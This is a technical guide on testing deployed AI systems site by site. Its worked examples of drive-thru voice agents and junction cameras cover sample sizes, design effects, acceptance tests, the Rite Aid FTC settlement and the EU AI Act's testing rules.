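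An agency can therefore reasonably use one model everywhere, as long as it sets the zones and timing and tests detection at each junction. If Florida had tested the thermal camera only at the Tampa crosswalk, it would not have known how many pedestrians the camera would miss in Tallahassee.

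## Deciding how many sites and how many samples to test

The two Florida crosswalks are enough to show that the thermal camera's performance varies by site, but too few to estimate well how much it varies or how the camera would perform at a third crosswalk.

Suppose a restaurant chain wants to put a voice agent in 200 drive-thrus and tries it at 20 of them first. It checks 100 orders (interactions) at each site and counts an order as a success if the order record matches what the customer asked for. The agent gets 92% of the 2,000 orders right. The sites' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so if the rates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of sites are within 5 points of the average.

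### Why the site is the unit of evidence

The simplest calculation pools all 2,000 orders:

92% ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) = 92% ± 1.2 points

This gives a 95% interval of 90.8% to 93.2%. The formula assumes that the orders are 2,000 independent draws from the whole fleet, but orders at one shop share the same walls, microphone and traffic. If the pilot includes two unusually loud shops, the noise degrades results on all 200 of their orders.

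The chain should instead treat the 20 shop scores as its data. Scores differ partly because the shops really differ, which contributes a variance of 5² = 25 squared points. They also differ because of luck in which 100 orders the chain checked, which contributes about 7.1. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √32.1, or 5.7 points, and the interval is

92% ± 2.09 × 5.7 / √20 = 92% ± 2.7 points

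or 89.3% to 94.7%. The multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96 because 20 shops give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the average. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for groups of similar size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of orders per shop and ρ is the correlation between orders at the same shop. In the example, ρ is 0.05² / (0.92 × 0.08), or about 0.034. Even this small correlation produces a design effect of about 4.4, because each order is correlated with the 99 others from its shop. The 2,000 orders therefore give about as much information about the fleet's average as 460 independent orders would.

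A chain can also calculate the design effect directly from its results by dividing the observed variance of the group scores by the variance expected from chance alone, which here is 32.1 / 7.4. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for repeated judgments by language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for language-model tests in which several questions share one passage. The correction treats a group as one observation if its answers are perfectly correlated, and counts every answer separately if they are uncorrelated.

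For the same 2,000 orders, the chain learns more about the fleet's average by visiting more shops.

| Shops × orders per shop | Design effect | Equivalent independent orders | Margin on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 200 | 7.8 | 260 | ±3.8 points |
| 20 × 100 | 4.4 | 460 | ±2.7 points |
| 40 × 50 | 2.7 | 750 | ±2.0 points |
| 100 × 20 | 1.6 | 1,220 | ±1.5 points |

Checking more orders at the same 20 shops barely narrows the margin of error. Even with unlimited orders at each shop, it would be ±2.3 points, because shops differ. But visiting a new shop costs more than checking another order, and 20 orders give little information about any single shop.

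The design effect also depends on the model. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* compares several wildlife models on the same pictures and calculates its intervals by *bootstrapping* sites, which means drawing camera sites at random with repeats allowed, recalculating accuracy, doing this 1,000 times and keeping the middle 95% of results. (One of its three datasets has no site labels, so it draws picture sequences there.) The interval was 89.4% to 90.8% for the best model and 50.3% to 55.7% for SpeciesNet, Google's global wildlife model. Compared with the intervals expected for independent pictures, the first was about twice as wide and the second more than four times as wide. Those widths imply design effects of about 4 and 21, so the same 27,678 pictures gave about as much precision as 7,000 independent ones for the first model and 1,300 for the second. A chain that changes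 its model therefore can't assume its old sample size is still enough.

### Leave-one-site-out testing

If the chain buys a finished model and changes nothing, all 20 pilot shops are already held-out sites. If its developers want to train or tune the agent on the pilot recordings, they can still get a fair test by leaving out one shop at a time:

1. Set aside everything recorded at shop 1.
2. Build the agent from the other 19 shops, including the volume normalization, thresholds and choice of model.
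3. Test that agent on shop 1 and write down the score.
4. Go back to the original model, set aside shop 2 and repeat, until every shop has had its turn.
5. Look at all 20 scores before averaging them.

The developers then build the agent they will install, using data from all 20 shops. That agent has no held-out score of its own, but the 20 scores estimate how well it should do at a new shop. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) uses the same procedure on brain-scan data from 19 sites, fitting on 18 and predicting the one left out. It also cautions that a bad result at a held-out site can come from a different baseline there, so it doesn't prove that the relationship the model learned is absent. At a drive-thru, changing the volume threshold might fix the problem.

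Baygin and colleagues distinguish a pooled average score, which weights every order equally, from an equal-site average, which weights every site equally. Suppose one busy shop supplies 1,000 orders with 98% right, and nine others supply 100 each with 88% right. The pooled average is 93.3%, which describes a typical order if the busy shop's share of trade is realistic. The equal-site average is 89.0%, which describes a typical shop.

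Splitting audio data at random into training and test sets can overstate a model's accuracy. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports 70% accuracy when short frames were split at random and 41% when all frames from a recording were kept in the same set. Even the 41% may overstate accuracy at a new site, because training and test recordings can come from the same site.

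Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, tried to detect nearby ships in underwater recordings from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada. They measured the chance that a recording with a ship nearby gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.661 with a random split and 0.612 at unseen stations, a loss of about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing.

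The 95% intervals for those two results overlap. But Spadon and colleagues also calculated the difference at each station, which cancels out the effect of some stations being harder than others, and the interval for the difference was 0.040 to 0.056. A chain comparing two voice agents should likewise test both at the same shops. Otherwise it may need far more shops to tell which is better.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (November 2026) argues that camera-trap models need to be tested at unseen sites, rather than on random splits, before anyone relies on them. The paper's best model scored 90.1% at unseen African sites. At the same sites, SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 65 million pictures, scored 53.0%, and two single-step detectors trained on the same regional collection as the best model scored 55.6% and 54.7%.

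SpeciesNet's score depends partly on how its answers were marked. For almost a third of the pictures, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the animal's family, which is useful in a survey but can't trigger an alarm for one species. The paper also doesn't test any one model on both a random split and unseen sites, so the size of the random-split error has to be estimated from studies like the two on sound. Its case for testing at unseen sites is still strong. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* took its test pictures from the same pool as its training pictures, and it warns that scores obtained this way routinely drop at new sites.

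With hundreds of sites, retraining the model once per site takes a lot of computing. Developers can instead hold out groups of sites in turn, or reserve some sites permanently for testing, as Koh and colleagues did with 80 of their 323 cameras. With very few sites, no method gives a precise answer. Baygin and colleagues note that ten thousand pictures from three centers still count as only three experiments.

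### What to expect at the next site

The interval of 89.3% to 94.7% is for the average of all shops. Shop 21 could easily fall outside it. To predict its true success rate, the chain has to combine the spread between shops (5 points) with the uncertainty about the average (1.3 points):

92% ± 2.09 × √(5² + 1.3²) = 92% ± 10.8 points

This *prediction interval* runs from about 81% to almost 103%, but no shop can score above 100%. The formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, even though a shop can score far below 92% and at most 8 points above it. The interval is best read as roughly 81% to 100%.

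Statisticians usually avoid the overshoot by working in *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 92% becomes 2.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. Log-odds have no upper limit, and any value converts back to a rate below 100%. A bell curve in log-odds with center 2.62 and standard deviation 0.66 has about the same average and spread as the example, and gives a prediction interval of about 77% to 98%.

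Suppose the chain won't accept a shop below 85%. That is 1.4 standard deviations below the average, so the ordinary bell curve predicts that about 8% of shops will fall short, or 16 in a fleet of 200. The log-odds curve predicts 9%, or 18 shops. The choice of curve matters more for the worst shops. The ordinary bell curve predicts less than one shop in the fleet below 75%, while the log-odds curve predicts two. Twenty pilot shops are too few to show which curve is right.

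Twenty shops are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the estimate of the true standard deviation from 20 shops is 5 points, its 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.8. Even if the average is exactly 92%, the number of shops below 85% could be between 4 and 37, so the pilot doesn't justify budgeting for exactly 16 repairs.

Real spreads between sites can be larger than the example's 5 points. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* reports the accuracy of BioCLIP 2, a general wildlife model, at 546 cameras without any local training. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. If accuracy across cameras followed a bell curve, these counts would imply a standard deviation of about 9 points. Wildlife recognition is a different task from taking orders, but 5 points is not a cautious estimate.

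### Choosing pilot sites by type

All of these calculations assume that the pilot shops resemble the rest of the fleet, and no formula can correct for a kind of site that the pilot left out. Chains tend to choose pilot shops near headquarters, with keen managers and good internet connections, and those may also be the quiet suburban ones.

The chain can use the site surveys to sort all 200 shops into types before choosing which to test. Suppose it sorts them by background noise and by whether walls enclose the lane. Suppose also that shops of the same type differ with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and that the types' true averages are as follows:

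| Type | Shops in the fleet | Average success | Shops expected below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, open | 100 | 95% | 0 |
| Quiet, enclosed | 40 | 92% | 1 |
| Loud, open | 40 | 89% | 4 |
| Loud, enclosed | 20 | 83% | 15 |

The fleet still averages 92%, with an overall standard deviation of 5 points, but three-quarters of the failing shops are now in one type that makes up a tenth of the fleet. A single bell curve also underestimates the number of failing shops, giving 16 instead of 20, because it doesn't account for the cluster of bad ones.

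If the chain picks pilot shops in proportion to the fleet, it gets ten quiet open shops and only two loud enclosed ones. The margin on the average shrinks from ±2.7 to about ±2.0 points, since the mix of types no longer depends on chance. Picking five of each type gives a slightly wider margin, ±2.3 points, but the chain learns much more about the type most likely to fail. It then has to weight each type's average by that type's share of the fleet, because a plain average of the four types would be 89.8%, which is too low.

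Within each type, the chain should pick shops at random. Otherwise the manager who volunteers may again run the easiest one.

Every shop has both day and night orders, so the chain can split each shop's 100 orders between the two. This keeps the effect of time of day from being confused with the effect of location.

Features other than noise and walls may matter more. In the ship study, the share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.5% to 99.8% between deployments. For a camera that reports waiting cars, the chain might therefore sort shops by how often the lane is empty. After the pilot, it can check whether shops of the same type have similar scores. If their scores vary as much as scores across the whole fleet, the types aren't useful and the chain should look for other features.

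### Judging a single site

One pilot shop gets 84 of its 100 orders right. Its true rate is probably a little higher, because a low score tends to combine a weaker shop with some bad luck. *Partial pooling* allows for this by moving each shop's score toward the average:

estimate = w × shop's score + (1 − w) × average

The weight w is the true variance between shops divided by the total variance of their scores, here 25 / 32.1 = 0.78. The estimate is 0.78 × 84 + 0.22 × 92, or about 85.8%. This is equivalent to adding about 28 imaginary orders with the fleet's usual 92% success rate. If a shop had only 20 real orders, the imaginary ones would outweigh them, so a shop that got 17 right (85%) would have an estimate of 89%.

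This estimate puts the shop just above the 85% limit, but its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 91%. The estimate also depends on which average the chain uses. If the shop is loud and enclosed, the chain should pull the shop's score toward the 83% average for that type, which gives about 83.4%. If the shop is quiet and open, the same score gives about 87.4%. Partial pooling is good for ranking shops and planning repairs, but a shop shouldn't pass its acceptance test because other shops did well.

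*Position* (2025) discusses a Bayesian model for grouped questions that works in a similar way, with a separate success rate for each group and a setting for how similar the groups are. It also warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a shop gets 20 out of 20 orders right, the usual formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty after only 20 orders.

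To decide how many orders a shop's own test needs, the chain has to say which difference matters and which mistakes it can tolerate. Suppose it wants to flag a shop at 85% when a good shop gets 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging a good shop and wants an 80% chance of catching the bad one. The approximate number of orders is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 114

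An exact calculation gives a somewhat larger number. The formula also assumes that a shop is good until its results suggest otherwise. If the chain instead assumes that a shop is no better than 85% until its results show otherwise, the number rises to about 136. Smaller differences take many more orders to detect, with about 1,220 needed to tell 90% from 92%.

These numbers all apply to independent orders placed under normal conditions. If a tester places 114 orders in one afternoon, the orders share that afternoon's traffic and weather, so they give less information than 114 orders spread over a week.

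Testing many shops also produces false alarms. If all 200 shops were good, a test with a 5% error rate would still flag about ten of them. Suppose instead that 184 shops are at 92% and 16 are at 85%. The test would flag about nine of the good shops and 13 of the bad ones, so 40% of the flags would be wrong. Retesting the flagged shops with new orders would clear almost all of the good ones, but also two or three of the bad ones. Alternatively, the chain could make the first test strict enough that it has at most a 5% chance of flagging even one good shop in the fleet. Each shop would then need about 316 orders.

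A serious failure, such as giving a customer wrong allergy advice, may not occur during a test. The *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate when that happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 / n, so 100 orders without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that ruling out a 1% rate with the same 5% error takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

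Kaur's calculation assumes approximately independent trials, but orders from the same shop aren't independent evidence about the whole fleet. If 299 clean orders come from one shop, they rule out a 1% rate there but provide almost no evidence about the other shops. The chain can apply the same arithmetic to shops. If it picks 20 at random and none has a certain fault, up to 14% of shops could still have it. A fault that occurs only when a talking crosswalk is next to the microphone will never appear in a pilot that doesn't include such a shop, however many orders the chain checks.

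### When testing every site seems too expensive

A full test at all 200 shops would take 200 × 114 = 22,800 orders, and someone has to compare each one with what the customer asked for. At two minutes an order, that is less than four hours of work per shop, which may be reasonable for a chain that is already sending an installer to every site. Testing every shop is much harder to justify for differences or rare failures that take thousands of orders per shop to detect.

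| Approach | Orders to check | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full test at every shop | 22,800 | Small differences and rare failures |
| Full test at the 60 loud shops, 20 orders at each of the 140 quiet ones | 9,640 | Quiet shops that are moderately bad |
| Prediction from unlabeled recordings | None, once the method works | Shops where the agent is confidently wrong |

Testing by type saves more than half of the work, and the short check can still catch a serious fault, such as a badly wired microphone. If the chain investigates any quiet shop with five or more failures in 20 orders, it will catch 95% of shops with a true success rate of 60% and flag fewer than 2% of those at 92%. But it will catch only about 17% of shops at 85%, so testing by type is a good choice only if the pilot has shown that quiet shops rarely do that badly.

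The option that takes the least work is to predict accuracy at the new shop without checking any answers there. One approach relies on *accuracy-on-the-line*, the finding that, under some kinds of shift, models' accuracy on new data rises in a nearly straight line with their accuracy on familiar data. Fitting that line still requires labeled data from the new shop. *Agreement-on-the-line* is meant to avoid this by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, which requires no labels. When agreement follows the same line as accuracy, developers can use it to estimate accuracy.

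*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agreement and nine other label-free methods ranked trained models by their true accuracy on new data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation was above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Agreement scored 0.991 on small pictures with artificial noise and blur, but 0.508 and 0.422 on the two camera-trap datasets, which have real changes of location. None of the ten methods was effective on either camera-trap dataset.

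Even a good score there wouldn't solve the installer's problem, because Yu and colleagues ranked different models in the same new setting, whereas a chain has one agent and needs to rank its shops. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* comes closer by comparing one model's average confidence with its accuracy at each of the 546 cameras. The two were moderately related, but many cameras didn't fit the pattern, and the study concludes that confidence alone can't reliably predict accuracy at a new site.

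Agreement between models also fails to reveal errors they share. Two speech recognizers may both transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty," and two vision models may both classify a driver collecting a phone order as a waiting customer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested ways to detect such false agreement in language models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One type of detector scored 0.824 when trained on labeled examples of the target data, but only 0.641 when trained on labels from other datasets. A simple measure that used no labels scored 0.705. Labels from old sites may therefore be a poor substitute for labels from a new one, though nobody has shown the same result for audio or camera systems.

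Label-free measures can still help a chain decide which shops to test first, such as those where the agent's confidence is unusually low or two recognizers often disagree. High confidence isn't a good reason to skip the test, since the agent may be just as confident at a shop where it mistakenly takes orders from the next lane.

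## Testing one site before it opens

A *site acceptance test* determines whether the system may go live at one site, using pass marks that the installer sets beforehand. The test described here has six steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort so that a site with no chance of passing fails early. The hours in the table are illustrative figures for a drive-thru voice agent.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
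|---|---|---|---|
| State the permitted conditions | Hours and tasks that nobody meant the agent to handle | Anything nobody thought of | A few hours, plus any trade the limits exclude |
| Survey the site | Noise, echo, glare, blocked views, nearby voices | What the agent does with them | A day's work and a week of logging |
| Replay recorded orders with the site's own noise or light | Words lost to noise, objects lost to glare | Raised voices, faults in the installed equipment | About 4 hours |
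| Test live on location | Bad wiring, self-interruption, reactions to crosswalk messages | Customers who behave unlike testers | About 9 hours |
| Run silently beside staff | Real accents, hesitation and side talk | Anything that depends on customers hearing the agent | About 10 hours, and a week's delay |
| Open with a person ready to take over | Customers' reactions to the agent | Rare failures, and errors the listener misses | Up to 168 hours over two weeks |

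### Choosing what to measure

Word error rate (WER) is easy to calculate once someone has written a correct transcript, but it poorly predicts whether the agent will complete its task. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out spoken instructions on a computer. It used 50 tasks under ten input conditions, including different speech recognizers, and compared several transcript measures with the agent's score on each task. The correlation with task score was 0.220 for WER (or its character-level equivalent), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

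The paper's own task-based measure had a higher correlation, 0.466. It breaks each instruction into the smallest requirements that affect the grade, such as a filename or a number, and checks which of them survive in the transcript. It then uses the task's grading rules to work out the score a perfect agent could still get. Based on the squared correlations, WER accounts for about 5% of the variation and the task-based measure for about 22%. Both shares are low partly because agents also fail for reasons unrelated to speech. Even with the original written instructions, the average score was only 41%.

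WER looks more useful for comparing whole systems. When Chiba and colleagues averaged the results for each of the ten conditions, its correlation rose to 0.514, though the task-based score's correlation reached 0.870. The task runs used synthetic speech without street noise, and the instructions were long, typically taking people almost two minutes to read aloud. The gap may therefore be different for a burger order, but WER will still count a harmless error the same as a serious one.

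A higher task-based score on the transcript doesn't guarantee a better result either. With one recognizer, a correction step that restored names and technical terms raised this score from 7.7% to 23.2%, but the agent's actual task score stayed at about 22.7%. An acceptance test therefore has to let the agent act and then check the order.

The installer can use WER to diagnose failures and set limits on four other measures:

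- *Task success*: the final order is right, and the agent did nothing prohibited on the way.
- *Wrong actions*: every prohibited action counts, even if the agent corrects it later.
- *Handovers*: counted as a share of all orders.
- *User effort*: extra turns, repeated information and waiting.

Any one of these measures can look good even when the agent performs badly. An agent that hands every order over to staff never gets one wrong, and an agent that asks for everything three times may get every order right but cause a long queue.

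### Permitted conditions and the replay test

Before testing, the installer writes down the hours, noise levels, weather, languages and tasks for which the agent may take orders. Staff handle the rest. An installer who sets these limits after seeing the results will be tempted to exclude whatever the agent failed at.

A limit is only useful if something at the site can enforce it. A speaker post can measure background noise and pass the next order to staff when the noise is too high, but it can't predict when a bystander will speak.

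Limits also reduce the number of orders the system can take. In the earlier example, a driver at two meters reaches the microphone at 54 dB, so a background limit of 46 dB keeps the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at 8 dB or better. If the survey finds background noise of 50 dB at lunch, staff will have to take the lunch orders. The chain may then decide that the site isn't worth automating, which is better to learn before paying for live tests.

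For the replay, a technician mixes recorded orders with noise from the survey, adds the site's measured echo and feeds the result to the agent. Running the same orders without the added noise and echo shows how many failures the site's sound caused. In one office, good recognizers got similar results with simulated and measured echo, but the mixture is still an approximation because it doesn't capture how drivers raise their voices when a bus pulls up.

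To test a camera, the technician runs the model on pictures saved during the survey. Adding artificial glare to pictures from another site is a poor substitute, because clipping happens in the sensor and depends on the camera's settings.

### The TRACE procedure

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a procedure for this kind of matched comparison. The paper calls the procedure TRACE, after its five steps, and illustrates it with an assistant that orders deliveries.

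1. **Task.** Define success and the prohibited actions. The agent must end with exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, within limits on time and turns. It may not guess the number, or place a wrong order and cancel it later.
2. **Recording.** Choose the original speech, here "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street," and mark where "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** Make a changed copy. In the example, silence replaces "fifteen," and the tester checks that nothing else reveals the number.
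4. **Comparison.** Run the same agent on both versions, with the same settings and a fresh conversation each time. A simulated user follows the same rule in both runs about whether to answer questions.
5. **Effects.** Score the result, any prohibited actions, recovery from errors and the user's effort.

Ivry and colleagues then suppose that a tester does this with ten recordings:

| | Original | Number removed |
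|---|---|---|
| Right order in the end | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Conversations with a prohibited action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Task success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Recovery attempts completed | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra user turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ivry and colleagues made up these counts to show the arithmetic. Nobody has yet tested whether TRACE finds more faults than existing methods.

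The example shows why the tester has to look at more than the final order. With the number removed, two of the eight correct orders were lucky guesses, and a wrong guess would send a package to the wrong address. In the other two failures, the agent asked for the number but the user refused to continue. With the original audio, the agent once placed a wrong order and replaced it after the user objected. A tester who ran only the damaged recordings might have blamed all the failures on the missing number.

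Ten pairs are far too few for a real decision. If the three lost successes were the only conversations whose outcome changed, and the damage made no difference, all three changes would go in the same direction one time in four.

The expected behavior depends on which words are still audible over the noise. If a bus passes while a driver orders "a large coffee" and the words are still audible, the agent should take the order as usual. If the bus drowns out "large," the agent should ask for the size. Ivry and colleagues also distinguish changes that alter the right answer, such as adding another speaker to a recording when the question is how many people are talking. At a drive-thru, adding a passenger who asks for fries would change the correct order.

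In the delivery example, the user's reply to the agent's question has no added noise. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide failures. At a junction, the bus may still be there when the driver repeats the order, so the installer should keep the noise playing throughout the conversation.

### Live tests, silent running and a supervised opening

Live testers drive up and order from cards that list items instead of sentences, so they have to phrase the orders themselves. Some change their minds halfway or let a passenger add something, while a colleague presses the crosswalk button. Together, the orders should test for failures of content, speaker and timing. The orders go to a test register so that the kitchen doesn't prepare the food.

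In *silent running*, the agent listens to real customers and fills in an order, but nobody hears its replies and the kitchen never receives its order. Staff serve the customers as usual, and a checker compares the agent's order with the one staff entered. Staff make mistakes too, so the checker should listen to the recording whenever the two orders differ, and to a sample of the recordings where they agree.

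Silent running can overstate the agent's accuracy, because staff often read the order back, and if the agent hears this, it gets the order a second time, more clearly. The installer should feed it only the customer's side of the conversation. Silent running can also understate the agent's accuracy, because the agent can't ask about a word it missed. The checker should separate orders the agent would have asked about from those it got wrong.

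When the agent starts taking customers' orders, a staff member listens to every order and can cut in. This looks like by far the most expensive step, but the listener is usually someone who would otherwise be taking the orders, so the site is delaying its savings rather than spending more. Someone who has heard 50 correct orders in a row may stop listening closely, so a different person should check some of the recordings each day.

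### A filled-in acceptance sheet

This sheet is for a voice agent at a drive-thru beside a junction. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | One lane, with a talking crosswalk signal 4 meters from the microphone |
| System | No changes to the agent, menu or microphone settings during the test |
| Hours | 6:30 to 11:30 a.m. and 2 to 9 p.m.; staff take orders at lunch, when the background reaches 50 dB |
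| Permitted conditions | Background of at most 46 dB over the past minute, wind below 9 miles per hour, orders in English |
| Permitted tasks | Take, change and cancel orders; staff answer all allergy questions |
| Replay | 100 recorded orders, with and without the site's sound; at most 5 more failures with it |
| Live test | 136 orders over six days, in both morning and afternoon hours; at least 123 successes |
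| Crosswalk | Testers press the button during 40 of the live orders; the message doesn't hold, change or cut short any of them |
| User effort | At most 0.5 extra customer turns per live order, on average |
| Silent running | 300 real orders; at most 1 includes an item requested by someone outside the car |
| Supervised opening | Two weeks with a staff member listening; handovers of at most 15% |
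| Stop at once | The agent answers an allergy question, or nobody is free to take over |
| Stop and investigate | Six or more of the 20 orders checked that day are wrong |
| Decision | The regional operations manager signs; neither the vendor nor the shop's manager can waive a pass mark |

The number of live orders, 136, comes from the earlier sample-size calculation for telling a shop with a true success rate of 92% from one at 85%. A shop at 85% has less than a 5% chance of getting at least 123 orders right, while a shop at 92% has about an 80% chance. About one in five shops at 92% will therefore fail and need a retest with new orders. The chain should limit the number of retests, because three attempts could raise an 85% shop's chance of passing to as much as 14%.

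Every extra pass mark also makes it harder for a good shop to pass. If a shop has a 90% chance of meeting each of five marks, and the results are independent, it has a 59% chance of meeting all five. The chain may want to treat the less important measures as warnings.

The limit in the daily stop rule needs the same care. With 20 checks a day for two weeks, a shop that gets 92% of orders right has about a 5% chance of having at least one day with six or more wrong orders. If the limit were five, the chance of reaching it would be 23%, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule.

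The crosswalk check is weaker than it looks. Forty orders without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 7%.

### The Rite Aid case

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The software compared faces captured by store cameras with a watchlist and alerted staff when it found a match. For most people on the list, staff were instructed to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

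The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had run a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were wrong. Rite Aid also got no accuracy results from its two vendors, both of which disclaimed the accuracy of their matches. After one false match, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

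Rite Aid's written standards covered the lighting and pose of watchlist pictures, but the FTC alleged that the company often ignored them. An employee told a vendor that most of the pictures the cameras had captured for the list were inadequate. The cameras didn't adjust to changes in daylight, and they took their worst pictures at night, when many of the incidents happened. A survey of the cameras by day and by night could have found both problems.

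Results also differed between stores. One picture from a store in the Bronx triggered over 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The complaint doesn't separate the effects of camera, lighting and customers, so not all of these differences can be attributed to the sites themselves.

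Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts, so Rite Aid could not calculate an error rate. The FTC had to infer many of the false matches from geography, for example when the same person appeared to be in New York and California within 24 hours.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had ended a pilot in a limited number of stores more than three years earlier. The FTC found that a single watchlist entry had triggered alerts in over 130 stores, so the system ran in at least that many.

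The settlement, in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. If the company uses any other automated system that analyzes people's bodies or voices for security, it must:

- test the system before use and at least once a year, under conditions that "materially replicate" actual use
- measure how often the results are wrong and identify the causes
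- review which stores use the system and where its equipment sits inside them
- enforce written quality standards for the pictures or sound
- record whether each result was wrong and what staff did about it
- stop using the system, or not start, without reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate

The order binds only Rite Aid and doesn't specify how many stores the company must test. But a test in one well-lit store would hardly replicate the conditions in a dark one, so the company would probably have to test at least one store of each type. The FTC also requires express consent from the people whose faces or voices the company uses in a test.

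### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, as far as the system's purpose demands, according to paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10*. The rule does not cover systems outside the high-risk class.

The rule isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a starting date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their role in certain regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design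 doesn't change, which matters to a city that already has cameras at its junctions.

*Annex III* includes remote identification of people by face or voice, emotion recognition, and safety components in road traffic, but not ordinary order-taking. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and *Biometrics* give examples from its draft guidelines.

| System | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
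|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyzes traffic but triggers no signal changes | No |
| Identifies a burglary suspect from a private security camera | Yes |
| Uses a thermal camera only to detect that people are present | No |
| Infers a caller's anger to decide when to hand over to a person | Yes |

The last example could surprise a restaurant chain. A drive-thru agent that hands over to staff when a customer sounds angry might count as high-risk, but one that hands over after two failed attempts at an order would not.

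The status of junction cameras is less settled than it appears in the table. In 2026 the European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only improve performance or efficiency. A vendor might argue that its cameras only shorten waiting times, but that would be hard to defend for a system that holds traffic while someone is still crossing.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* also requires testing before use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds," which is close to setting pass marks beforehand. Neither Article 9 nor Article 10 explicitly requires a test at every site. A developer with data from fifty varied junctions could argue that it had met Article 10(4), even if nobody had tested the system at the fifty-first.

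## Repairing a site that fails and rechecking it over time

Suppose a drive-thru beside a busy junction gets 110 of its 136 test orders right, when it needed 123. The score doesn't show whether the microphone, its position, the time of day or the model is at fault. If the chain replaces everything at once, it may fix the site without learning which change mattered, and it will have to pay for all the same changes at the next failing site.

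### Finding the cause

The technician should change one thing at a time.

| Change | How to compare | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Mount a new one beside the old one and record the same orders through both | The old one is faulty or too noisy |
| Position | Add an identical microphone a meter closer to the driver | Distance, echo or a nearby noise source |
| Hour | Repeat the same list of orders at a quiet time | Noise that comes and goes |
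| Model | Replay saved recordings through a different recognizer | The words are in the recording and the current model misses them |

The technician can test both versions on the same spoken orders, except when comparing different hours, so that having easier or harder customers doesn't affect the result. Suppose the new microphone gets 12 orders right that the old one got wrong, and the old one gets 3 right that the new one got wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

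Replacing the speech recognizer can change number formatting as well as accuracy. Mansoor and colleagues found that Qwen's recognizer wrote 68% of the numerals in their scripts as words, such as "seven" for "7", while two other systems turned about 41% of number words into digits. If the ordering software expects "2 burgers" and receives "two burgers", the order may fail even though the new recognizer recognized the speech correctly.

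Some failures happen only when two conditions occur together. Truck noise may cause misheard orders only when drivers stop too far from the post, so either a closer microphone or a quieter street would fix the problem. If no single change is enough, the technician has to try changes in pairs. Someone should also listen to recordings of the failed orders. If a person can't make out the words either, the repair has to improve the sound.

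### Moving, shielding and lighting

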